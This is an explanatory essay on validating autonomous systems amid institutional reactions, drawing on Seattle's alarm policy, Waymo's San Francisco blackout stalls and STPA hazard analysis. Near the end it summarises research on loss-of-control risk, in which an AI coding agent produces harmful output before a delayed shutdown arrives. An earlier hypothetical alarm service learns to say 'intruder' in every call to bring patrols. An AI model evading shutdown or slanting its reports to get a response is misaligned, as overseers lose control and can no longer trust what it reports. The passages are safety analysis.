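# Verifying and validating autonomous systems when people and institutions react to them

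## What verification and validation mean when the surroundings react

Engineers verify and validate a system to decide whether it is fit for use. Verification means checking that the system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the system, including its specification, does what people need in the setting where they use it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, phrases verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

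Verification and validation are both harder for autonomous systems, which choose how to achieve the goals people give them. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a position paper from a working group of robotics engineers, use "autonomous" only for systems that act with little human intervention in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A driverless taxi and a software agent that trades shares both qualify, but a robot on an assembly line does not, however clever it is, because the factory controls everything it can encounter. Autonomous systems also change how the people and organisations around them behave, and then have to cope with the changed behaviour.

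The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which designers intend a system to work. The term comes from the car industry, and the standard definition, which Leahy and colleagues quote, lists the environment, place, time of day, and traffic and road features as examples. The list is open-ended, so a developer could add the conduct of the local police, but nothing in the examples would prompt them to. An institution is an organised body with rules and powers, such as a fire department, a regulator, a court, a school district, or a software project that decides whose code to accept.

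### A burglar alarm that works and brings nobody

A household alarm with a motion sensor has a short specification. When something moves in the empty house, the alarm signals a monitoring company, which calls the police. An installer can verify this in a minute by walking through the living room. But the owner's purpose is to have an officer come, which the installer's test doesn't check.

Since 1 October 2024, Seattle police have responded to burglar alarms only when the alarm company can offer supporting evidence such as video, audio, a panic alarm or an eyewitness, according to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring* page. The news report *Seattle police will need supporting evidence to respond to alarm calls* states that there were around 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023, of which 4% led to a crime report or an arrest. The interim police chief, Sue Rahr, attributed most of the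 false alarms to people accidentally tripping sensors. Those sensors had met their specification, since something had moved. A motion-only alarm that passed the installer's walk test in September would pass verification again in October. It would now fail validation, because a motion signal alone no longer brings the police.

Seattle police answered about 25,000 alarm calls a year before 2004, according to city figures reported by the trade site TMCnet. The city then passed an ordinance to cut false alarms, and the number fell to almost 15,000. In 2007, according to city data, false alarms still cost $1.2 million and took up the working time of twelve patrol officers. From January 2009, the police refused burglar alarm reports unless the alarm company had first made two phone calls to check the alarm.

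### The open-context argument

The specification could be extended to include the police, but Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* that no such additions can make it complete. They had in mind automated driving, whose surroundings they call an open context because nobody can describe them completely in advance and they keep changing after release.

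A design has to fit together a purpose (driving on a motorway), a context (German motorways in daytime) and a realisation (what engineers build). Nobody can fully specify one of these without the other two. For example, the description of the context should include metal structures beside the road if the car carries radar, but it can leave out heat radiation unless the car has a heat sensor or heat turns out to disturb the equipment. The purpose is also hard to specify. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the aimed purpose, which people have in mind but mostly leave unsaid, from the intended purpose, which is the part somebody wrote down. A customer can often say what the car ought to do in a particular situation, but nobody can list all the situations beforehand, so the written purpose stays abstract and readers supply the missing details differently.

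Engineers therefore work from models, which here include requirements, diagrams, simulations, code and a developer's mental picture. Every model leaves something out, on the assumption that the omitted part does not matter. If that assumption is false, even temporarily, there is a gap between the model and what it represents, which Poddey and colleagues call the deductive gap. This can happen at each step from product idea to requirements to code, and early gaps do the most damage because engineers derive each model from the one before. If a relevant fact is missing from the requirements, more careful programming cannot restore it, so engineers have to return to the stage where it was lost and redesign from there.

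A little notation, simplified from theirs, shows why this differs from verification. Let M be purpose, context and realisation as the developers model them, E the same three as they turn out in use, and V the set of acceptable combinations, in which losses stay below what society tolerates. The developers want two things to hold, and to go on holding under stress:

M ≈ E, and E ∈ V.

Nobody can inspect E or V directly. With an exact description of V, validation would reduce to verification, because developers would only have to compare the system with the description. Since no such description is available, Poddey and colleagues offer an indirect condition. At every level of detail, the developers list their assumptions, give evidence for each, attach monitors and fallback plans, and judge the whole argument against quality criteria. Monitors and fallback plans introduce further assumptions,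 so the developers repeat the process until they find no new ones.

Testing alone does not close the gap, because developers usually derive the tests from the same model as the design. If the model includes the assumption that the police will come, the tests will include it too, and the system will pass them. Poddey and colleagues call the result a misleading argument and consider it worse than missing evidence.

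Developers also cannot validate a system just once, because its context changes after release. The boundary of V changes too, since it depends on public expectations and court decisions, so an argument that was sound on release day can stop being sound even if the product does not change. Validation therefore has to be ongoing, and its central tools are assumption monitors, which are measurements that would show an assumption failing and that developers keep checking for as long as the system is in use. The monitors have to come from outside the model, or they will have the same blind spots. If no monitor covers an assumption, people discover that it has failed only when serious harm occurs. For the alarm, one monitor would be the share of calls to which an officer goes. The share of false calls would have been a better one, since it could have given warning years earlier.

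In *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of an American workshop series, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues similarly argue that developers should verify provisionally, then keep re-checking their assumptions and revising the design.

This work is all conceptual. Poddey and colleagues do not show a team carrying out the procedure, and they concede that handling so many interlocking assumptions was well beyond the tools of 2019. Their account also has a weakness on the question that matters most here, which is how surroundings react to a system. When they say that the context depends on the realisation, they mean that the design determines which parts of the surroundings are relevant. For example, using radar makes existing roadside metal relevant. In Seattle, the surroundings themselves changed, because alarms in use altered what the police did.

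### What the later agendas add

Leahy and colleagues distinguish surroundings that change over time from surroundings that the autonomous system itself changes, and list both among the sources of uncertainty. They also count legal, ethical and social factors as part of the environment, and warn that the techniques for describing a physical setting may not work for these factors.

Their most useful distinction is between a system that has left its operating conditions and one whose description of those conditions has become wrong. An alarm in a long power cut is an example of the first. A motion-only alarm in Seattle after October 2024 is an example of the second, because it operates within every condition on its data sheet, but the data sheet no longer describes the city. They say existing monitoring methods do not distinguish the two. They deliberately leave validation out of scope, although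 validation is what a reacting institution mostly undermines.

Song and colleagues consider general-purpose AI, including software agents. They call for safety assessments of how AI deployments interact with social, economic and political structures, because tests of a single system may miss the risks that arise from those interactions. In one of their examples, which involves no institutions, a car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. As self-driving cars spread, traffic can therefore stop resembling the conditions the car was trained in. They present this as research still to be done through theory, simulation and field tests, so their agenda offers no finished method to anyone who has to approve a system this year.

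### Three roles for an institution

The city of Seattle deals with alarms in three capacities. A developer who notices only one of them will be unprepared for the others.

Institutions set rules, such as the two-call requirement of 2009 and the registration and false-alarm fees that the City of Seattle bills to alarm companies, according to its *Monitored Alarms* page. Rules belong in the specification, and checking that a system obeys them is verification, provided that someone can turn the legal text into something testable. Leahy and colleagues expect this to be difficult. Designers used to settle legal and ethical demands during design, but an autonomous system's compliance depends on decisions it makes in use, and "reasonable" conduct is very hard to write down as a requirement.

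The city also reacts to the alarms, as it did when the police stopped going to unverified calls. Inspecting the product will not reveal this reaction, because it belongs to the context. Similarly, Topcu and colleagues anticipate that planners may have to rebuild crossings and pavements to keep pedestrians safe from driverless cars, and that this would change how residents get about. Fire crews also react when they work out new routines for a driverless taxi at an emergency.

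The city also decides who may operate, since every alarm-monitoring company there needs an annual licence. Elsewhere, regulators, courts and insurers play this role. They help set the boundary of V in the notation above, and they can change it after an accident or as the public learns what the technology is like.

The roles overlap. Irritation over false alarms is a reaction, but it becomes a rule once the city council votes on it. An alarm company that treated the city only as a source of rules would have consistently made its two phone calls from 2009 on and still been caught unprepared in 2024.

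### Where a model of the reaction can sit

Preparing for a reaction requires a reaction model, which is a statement of how people or institutions will change their behaviour in response to the system. The model may be one sentence or a large simulation, and the check it needs depends on where it is used.

The simplest place for a reaction model is the designer's analysis, where people reason from it but no software uses it. An example is "The police will keep answering motion alarms as long as most of them are real." *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern for specifications in which the system assumes that some properties hold and guarantees others in return. The sentence about the police is one of the assumptions. If it becomes false, a proof of the guarantee is still correct but no longer applies. Designers therefore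 need to check the assumption against evidence from outside their team, by asking the department, looking at what it did in 2004 and 2009, and monitoring whether the assumption still holds.

A reaction model can also be part of the test environment, for example as a simulated dispatcher who grows less willing to send a car as false calls pile up. A mistake in the model then directly affects the test result. Testers have to compare the simulated dispatcher with real ones, using records not used to build it. They also have to check who supplied its assumptions, because a simulated dispatcher written by the alarm's designers could lead to the same misleading argument again.

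The third place is inside the system. Leahy and colleagues point out that most autonomous systems will need some internal model of their context, that it is unclear how to verify such a model, and that its effects on the system's decisions are poorly understood. Checking the model's accuracy is not enough. Suppose an alarm service learns from experience that the word "intruder" brings a patrol car, and starts using the word in every call. Its model is accurate, but it now sends officers to places where there may be no intruder. Someone therefore also has to examine how the system uses its predictions, and do so again whenever it has learned more.

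Copying one reaction model into all three places ensures that the copies agree, but their agreement is not evidence that the model is right.

### Is this not true of all engineering?

An experienced engineer may object that surroundings have always changed, and it is true that neither change nor reaction began with autonomy. Rivers shift under bridges, traffic outgrows the forecast, and people react to burglar alarms, which are conventional devices. Farrell and colleagues concede that many of the points in their report apply to conventional systems too.

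It overlooks where the change comes from. Let C(t) be the context at time t. For a bridge in a changing climate,

C(t+1) = f(C(t), outside events).

For the alarm there are two more terms, R for the system as people use it and n for the number in use:

C(t+1) = g(C(t), R(t), n(t), outside events).

Because of the extra terms, three habits that work well for the bridge become unreliable. The first is relying on old records. Past weather records are still evidence about the weather after the bridge opens, but police records from before there were alarms contain no evidence of how dispatchers treat alarms. The second is collecting more data of the same kind to improve an estimate. This works for the weather, but a trial of a hundred alarms would have produced too few false calls for the department to care about, so its result would have been accurate for a hundred alarms and wrong for a city.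 Topcu and colleagues describe the general dilemma that nobody should deploy at scale without assurance, yet complete assurance is impossible without deployment at scale. The third is re-testing a repaired system against last year's recordings, which is unreliable because the repair changes R and so may change the context again. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about.

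Surroundings also react to older technology, as when a road draws extra traffic. Autonomy removes the person who used to adapt to such changes. Poddey and colleagues note that a driver constantly supervises the limited functions of driver assistance, whereas the developers of an autonomous vehicle take over responsibility for hazardous situations. If the police adopt a new way of closing roads, a human driver who hears about it adapts. Without a driver, either the system copes with the change or someone at the company has to notice it.

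Calling a change a reaction is a causal claim that needs support. Seattle's police gave two reasons for adopting verified alarm response. *Seattle Adopts Verified Alarm Response, Raising Alarm Industry & Public Safety Concerns* (Bosch, 2024), a trade press article, reports that the chief's letter presented the decision as a response to thousands of false alarm calls a year. The announcement also cited depleted resources. If the shortage of officers had been the only cause, the policy would have been an outside event rather than a reaction to the alarms, and fewer false alarms would not have prevented it. More likely, the shortage forced the department to drop some work, and the false calls led it to choose alarms. But nobody observed Seattle with the same shortage and fewer false alarms, so how much the alarms contributed to the decision remains a matter of judgement.

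## Mapping the institutions involved and writing requirements

Seattle's alarm companies could have foreseen trouble without predicting the exact policy of 2024. They needed a list of everyone whose decisions affected whether an officer would respond to a tripped sensor, and a sense of what would make each of them stop cooperating. Engineers make such lists through hazard analysis, in which they work out before release how a system could contribute to harm. One form of it, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, can include institutions as well as machinery.

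Leveson starts from control, whereas older methods mostly start from parts that break. In her account, a system stays safe as long as somebody or something keeps it within certain limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. A controller can be a piece of software, a dispatcher or a licensing agency. Each gives instructions, gets feedback on the results, and acts on a model of the situation that may be out of date. An accident can therefore happen even when every part works as designed.

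*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the four steps of STPA to systems containing AI. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can instruct whom and who receives feedback. Third, they list the unsafe control actions, which are instructions that would cause a hazard if given wrongly or not given. Fourth, they write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen.

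### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut, caused partly by a substation fire, hit about a third of San Francisco. Some residents had no power for more than 24 hours, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). Traffic signals went dark. Driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, sat at junctions with their hazard lights on, and the company halted its service until the next day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

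Waymo published its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance staff, who answer a driverless vehicle's questions without driving it. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited for answers in already congested streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

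San Francisco supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Waymo disclosed that about 70 people at a time assist its cars worldwide. City officials had struggled to reach the company until the mayor called personally. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold and that police had to help move cars at four or more intersections. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports her testimony, relying on SFGate. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said that stalled cars had kept emergency vehicles from reaching the substation.

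Accounts of the cause still differ. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, while Waymo cites only the backlog. Both could be true in different parts of the city, though staff could hardly have received a flood of requests unless many connections were working. SFist reports that at a state hearing in January, a lawyer for Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled because of slow confirmations, calling the number a trade secret. Without that number, the 7,000 successful crossings are hard to interpret. Comparing them with the 63 reports gives a failure rate below 1%, but the 63 includes only the stopped cars that somebody reported. The rate also doesn't account for severity, and a single stopped car can do disproportionate harm if it blocks a fire engine.

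### Losses and hazards

An analyst who applied STPA to that evening might list these losses: someone dies or is injured because help comes late, someone is hurt in the traffic around a stalled car, residents cannot leave a dangerous area, and police or fire crews spend time on stalled cars instead of the emergency.

A company could easily omit the last of these, because the city bears it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study of hazard analysis for AI, points out that engineers developed STPA for technologies where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft that could crash, but that people dispute which effects of AI count as harms, and the answer varies with the setting. At the March hearing, Carroll objected that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for Waymo. The company replied that responders themselves had asked for a way to move its cars, and that it wanted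 to limit the use of this feature. If Waymo's engineers alone had written the list of losses, it might not have included her objection.

Two hazards cover most of what went wrong or could have: a car stands still in a lane that emergency vehicles need, or a car enters an emergency scene and stays there. Analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, so the first becomes a requirement that a car must not stand still in such a lane. They usually add a second constraint for when the first is violated, for instance that the stopped car must clear the lane within a stated time.

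### Drawing who controls whom

The control structure for a robotaxi service must extend well beyond the company. The version below is simplified, and a real one would show a separate line for each kind of message.

| Controller | Instructions it can give | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| State regulators | Permits, limits on the fleet, suspension | How often and where cars stall |
| City emergency managers | Requests to the company; under the 2026 rules, orders closing an area to driverless cars | Whether the company has received the message and the cars have left |
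| Fire dispatch | Which crews go where | Which streets stalled cars are blocking |
| Police at a junction | Hand signals, road closures, moving a stalled car | Whether the car has understood |
| Company managers | Pausing the service, sending cars to park | The extent of the outage, the length of the queue |
| Remote assistance | Answers to a car's questions | What is happening around the car |
| The car's software | Steering, braking, asking for help | Signals, traffic, officers, whether an answer is coming |

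Analysts can use the diagram to look for people who have information or authority but not both. In San Francisco, city officials could see the blocked junctions, but they could reach the fleet only by telephone, and nobody answered promptly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its Public Utilities Commission had authority because they issue the permits, but they depended on the company for figures. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published through Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith calls local officials "some of the best informed and yet least empowered actors" in this field.

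The diagram also has to show relationships that nobody planned. Police officers usually control driverless cars only from outside, through hand signals and cones. That evening they also operated the cars, because nobody else could clear the junction. A diagram based on the company's procedures in November would have shown officers moving cars as an emergency feature, but by March the city was describing it as a routine burden. Analysts who never revise the diagram will miss the kind of change in behaviour that most threatens the system.

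A map with a single box labelled "car" also leaves out how cars affect each other. Smith was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and notes that staff might have to free particular cars before they could free the rest. That is difficult if the remote assistance software treats each car as a separate case.

### Unsafe control actions

For each instruction in the diagram, analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when they should not, it comes at the wrong time, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.

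A car at a dark traffic signal relies on remote staff for confirmation, and it stays where it is if no answer comes. If a staff member tells the car to proceed while a police officer is holding back its lane, the car may drive into crossing traffic. If the answer comes late, other vehicles may have closed in around the car, so it can no longer follow a correct instruction. Unlike a confirmation, which is momentary, the company's pause in service can also last for the wrong length of time. If managers end the pause early, they send cars back into streets where crews are still working.

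The same exercise applies to the institutions. Suppose the city can order driverless cars out of an area. It may forget to send the order, or send it after the cars have blocked the street. It may draw the area so large that residents without cars lose a way out, or reopen it while hoses still lie across the road. The car maker makes none of these mistakes, but each one changes the conditions the car has to handle.

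### Why the answer comes late

A loss scenario explains an unsafe action in enough detail for someone to prevent it. For the late confirmation, the explanation is mostly arithmetic. The numbers here are invented and are not estimates of Waymo's actual queue.

Suppose 40 people are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. Each person handles two requests a minute, so together they clear 80. Now 120 requests arrive every minute. The backlog grows by 40 a minute, and after 15 minutes

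(120 − 80) × 15 = 600 requests are waiting.

A car that sends a request at that moment is behind 600 others. Staff handle 80 requests a minute, so it waits 600 / 80 = 7.5 minutes, although every staff member is working at full speed and no equipment has failed. Even if power then returns and requests fall to 60 a minute, staff reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another half hour to clear it.

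A smaller outage producing 60 or even 75 requests a minute would have caused almost no delay. The wait stays close to zero until demand passes 80 requests a minute, then grows for as long as demand stays above that level. Waymo's experience of smaller outages was therefore real evidence that the confirmations worked, but gave little warning of what would happen in a larger one. Adding cars without adding staff moves the service towards the threshold while barely changing its daily figures.

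A queue of requests can also generate more requests. Smith has observed that companies in this industry lack adequate systems for managing requests that exceed their staff's capacity. He speculates that a poor system could make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Suppose that every 20 waiting cars obstruct enough traffic to cause one additional request a minute. After 15 minutes, about 890 requests would be waiting instead of 600, and the wait would be about 11 minutes. In practice, the size of the fleet limits the queue, because a car that is already waiting does not need to send another request.

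Managers could prevent the backlog in this example by employing 60 staff instead of 40, by cutting the time per request to 20 seconds, or by having the cars send fewer requests. Waymo chose to reduce requests and began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This removes one reason for many cars to send requests at once, but an earthquake could create another. Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, called for rules requiring backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Cyprus Mail reported both comments.

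Other scenarios lead to the same stalled car but need different remedies. The mobile network may fail, and extra staff would not help. Smith also suggests that staff may have answered but the cars rejected every option they offered. Or staff may give the cars good answers while the city waits an hour on a different telephone line to tell anyone which street the fire engines need. An analyst should keep all of these scenarios, because the public evidence does not show how much each contributed in December.

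### From scenarios to testable requirements

Engineers can test a requirement only if it states a measurable limit and the conditions under which the limit applies. California's DMV set some such limits in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials may electronically close an area to driverless cars, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules. Some took effect immediately, and the department is phasing in others.

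Both limits address failures that San Francisco experienced, but each still needs defined test conditions. A company can answer one test call in ten seconds on a quiet day and still leave callers on hold in the next blackout, so the test should reproduce blackout conditions. Testers could place as many calls at once as the city made on 20 December, at the lowest night staffing, with the confirmation queue already overloaded and one mobile network switched off. They should also count a call as answered only when the caller reaches a person who can move cars, since a recorded greeting would otherwise satisfy the rule.

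The two-minute limit applies to when the company sends the order, and cars may take much longer to leave. A company could comply by sending the order after 90 seconds and still have a car trapped between two others in front of a burning building. Its engineers therefore need their own requirement, such as that 95% of cars leave a closed area within five minutes and that the company sends a person to the rest. These figures are illustrative, and the city's fire department is better placed than the company to choose them. The test should start with some cars boxed in, because that is when the order matters most.

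Because of the backlog, the car itself needs a requirement, such as "A car that receives no answer within 20 seconds leaves the junction and waits where it blocks no lane." Engineers can test this in simulation and on a closed track by withholding the answer. The requirement would also make the system less dependent on demand forecasts, since a long queue would leave cars parked at the kerb instead of in the junction. Smith argues that how a car behaves in this situation affects how the industry should classify it. On the industry's standard scale, a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state without human help. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably level 3, in which a person remains the fallback.

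The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has made it harder for developers to leave encounters with first responders out of their specifications. In a letter to developers of driverless systems dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases".

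The last point concerns the operational design domain. In NHTSA's view, fire scenes are part of ordinary city driving, and a car that cannot handle them is unfit for the job its developer gave it. This applies even if the developer placed fire scenes outside the domain and planned for the car to stop and call for help. But the agency did not say how far from a fire engine a car must stay or how quickly it must clear a street. Until someone defines the demand to "get out of the way", engineers cannot verify a design against it as they can against California's 30-second requirement.

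Requirements can change how institutions behave. California's rules oblige companies to give responders access to a manual override and updated training. Both are sensible, since officers need a way to move a stalled car, but they also make it easier for a company to rely on officers. When Waymo's representative told the March hearing that the company had helped train 1,000 local responders, Mahmood answered that Waymo still seemed to expect roadside assistance from them and was offering to train them to do it better. A second requirement could limit this effect by capping how often responders have to use the override.

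### What the developers did and what followed

In December, after the power cut, Waymo promised the software update, better emergency procedures and more contact with responders. It said it had already trained more than 25,000 of them. By March it said the update was in place. At the hearing, its representative Sam Cooper took "full responsibility" for the communication gaps. Futurism reported that in the same week, a Waymo car frozen across a street in Austin forced an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting to reverse and find another route. Futurism mentions no blackout or overloaded queue, so the update may have had no bearing on that incident.

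Waymo's cars again contributed to gridlock in San Francisco during the celebrations on 4 July 2026. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state's transportation secretary for tighter rules covering major events and emergencies. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that the cars had stalled, run out of battery and needed towing over a string of such incidents in the city. Waymo had fixed the scenario it knew about with an update that helps cars cross dark junctions, but the same hazard recurred from other causes, such as batteries running out in traffic jams, which the update does not prevent.

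NHTSA's letter came four days after the holiday, but the pattern it described went back several months. The agency said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions and would use its enforcement powers against those who failed to address significant safety concerns. It did not commit to publishing what the companies told it. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, adds that the agency has started work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major federal guidance for their developers since 2017.

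Politicians have also proposed changes. On 28 July Congressman Kevin Mullin, with Lurie beside him, proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking responders and driving through crime scenes. In September San Diego's council considered a resolution supporting H.R. 10033, a House bill that would set federal emergency coordination requirements for makers and operators of driverless vehicles. The resolution also asked the state to give cities back control over driverless passenger services, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026). The council then called for more safeguards (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). A developer that drew its control structure in 2025 would now have to add the closed-area orders, and perhaps soon a federal rule and a stronger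 role for cities.

### Writing down what has to stay true

A safety argument depends partly on things the developer cannot control, so no requirement can guarantee them. The developer can still record them as assumptions. A useful record includes a claim about outside behaviour, a measure that would show the claim to be false, an owner and a trigger for review.

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what can happen without one. The car's developers assumed that the operator on board would intervene when a collision was imminent, so they did not design the software to brake hard in that situation. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the published investigations. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in October 2017, and it had no formal or automated way to monitor whether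 operators were paying attention. On the night of the crash, the operator looked away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car struck Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

For Uber's testing, the recorded claim would have been roughly that an operator is watching the road and can brake in time. The head of test operations would have owned the claim. The measure would have been the share of driving time that operators spend looking away, which the camera inside the car could have supplied. Any rise above an agreed limit, or any change in the number of operators, would have triggered a review. The cut from two operators to one would therefore have forced a review five months before the crash. That review might not have changed anything, since Uber had no dedicated safety manager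 for its testing and its staff had no power to halt it.

For a robotaxi service, three records might look like this. The thresholds are illustrative.

| | Remote assistance | Contact with the city | Responders' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Staff can answer all the cars that one event affects before those cars block traffic | City emergency managers can reach someone with power over the fleet within 30 seconds | Police and fire crews only rarely have to move our cars |
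| Owner | Head of remote operations | Duty manager for the fleet | Head of operations in the city |
| Measure | Requests per minute if every car in the largest power district asks at once, divided by the number staff can clear | Unannounced calls that the city places every month, some at night | Cars that responders move each month, from the city's own records |
| Trigger | Ratio above 0.7, or another city starts sharing the same staff | One failed call | More than five cars in a month |

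As a measure of remote assistance, the ratio of requests to staff capacity gives earlier warning than average waiting time. In the invented example, average waiting time would have looked excellent until requests reached the threshold of 80 a minute. Managers could have estimated the ratio, 120 / 80 = 1.5, before any outage from the size of the fleet and the staff roster.

The owner has to be someone who can act on bad news, for instance by keeping cars off the road until more staff are on duty. The measure should come from outside the company where possible because, as Poddey and colleagues noted, monitors can share the model's blind spots. California's new rules help by requiring companies to report when vehicles become immobilised, which Waymo had not disclosed figures on.

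The claim about responders' time concerns the possibility that officers will stop moving stalled cars. So far they have moved them and complained about it, but they could stop, as Seattle's police stopped answering unverified alarms. Part of the company's plan for clearing a junction would then fail without any change to its cars. The number of cars that officers have to move is the best early sign of how close they are to stopping.

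### How far to trust the analysis

Researchers have compared STPA with older methods a few times, on small systems and with mixed results. The older methods are usually fault tree analysis, in which analysts reason back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they ask how each component could fail. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students applied the three methods to the software of a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

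The study measured effectiveness by counting the different safety requirements that the students identified. STPA yielded more than FMEA or fault trees, but it took longer for analysts with little or no experience. The differences between the methods in effectiveness and time were statistically significant. The students' ratings of the methods' applicability, understandability and ease of use did not differ significantly, but the study may have had too few participants to detect a real difference. Identifying more requirements also does not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

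Sulaman, at Lund University in Sweden, compared STPA with FMEA on a car's forward collision-avoidance system and found that they gave similar results. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards in systems that contain machine learning. An extended version that also covers the development of the learned components found more, but it was more complex and took longer. The people proposing the extension made that comparison. All these studies concern technical equipment, so they do not measure how well STPA works when the diagram includes a fire department. The case for using it there is that analysts can place a city official who has information but no authority in a control structure, whereas a list of failing components has no obvious place for one.

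A recent application to AI companies produced a finding much like the one from San Francisco. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic developer, reconstructed from public documents, that uses an AI agent to write code for its own systems. Their diagram contains the company's safety and security oversight, its software engineers, the agent and the codebase. One of the unsafe control actions is a command to shut down the agent that arrives after it has already produced harmful output. No component has to fail for this to happen. The overseers recognise the danger but the company's decision procedure is slow, or the warning sits in a queue before it reaches them.

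In a separate analysis of published safety frameworks, the same researchers found a named role with authority to expand the use of a model but none with authority to reduce it. Companies may have such a person, but outsiders cannot tell. For robotaxis, California's rules give the equivalent authority to the DMV, which can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and operating weather.

STPA produces a list of scenarios without probabilities, so a manager can't use it alone to decide whether to spend money on more staff or on a second communications network. Carlucci and colleagues accept this limitation because they see no sound basis for estimating the probability of losing control of an AI system, an event with no catastrophic precedent. Robotaxi companies have less reason to accept it, since power cuts happen often enough to count and a simple queue model like the one above can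 show when staff will fall behind. They can use STPA to identify scenarios and other methods to quantify them. Past frequencies are least useful for predicting how institutions will react, because records of how often police helped come from a time when there were fewer cars to help.

STPA also has no stopping rule. Analysts can always split a box in the diagram or add another institution, and no calculation shows that the list of scenarios is complete. Carlucci and colleagues describe their own results as exploratory rather than exhaustive. A workable substitute is to bring in a second team that has not seen the first team's diagram, and to stop when its scenarios no longer change any requirement. This measures agreement between the teams, and both may still have missed the same thing. Barrett and colleagues warn that their framework covers a simple arrangement with one controller and does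 not fully deal with systems that have no single controller, a limitation that applies to city streets.

The results depend heavily on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards, and that these methods open such judgements to inspection but don't remove them. This is a serious weakness if a company gives a regulator one finished analysis as proof of safety, but it matters less if the people in the diagram help to draw it. A fire dispatcher, for example, would probably have asked in the first hour whom to call when a car blocks the street, and how long that person takes to answer.

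## Modelling how people and institutions adapt

A hazard analysis can record that police may one day stop clearing stalled robotaxis. Managers who must judge how many stalled cars the city will tolerate also need to know what would make the police stop, and how soon. A reaction model is meant to predict this, and its form depends on the kind of reaction. Statisticians can measure how thousands of loan applicants adjust their finances, but a city council may change an ordinance only once in ten years, which leaves too little data for the same approach.

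| Reaction | Example | What the model has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a rule | A company meets a 30-second limit on emergency calls with a recorded greeting | What passing is worth, and what each way of passing costs |
| Taking more risk because the system is careful | A pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car because such cars always brake | How far people trust the system to protect them, and how experience changes that trust |
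| Acting ahead of an automatic rule | Shareholders sell before a trading halt | What each person expects the others to do |
| Changing the rules | Seattle's police demand evidence before they respond to an alarm | Who can change the rule, what they hear about the system, how long they take |
| Closing a channel | A software project stops accepting security reports | How much work the receiving side can handle, and what it is able to shut |

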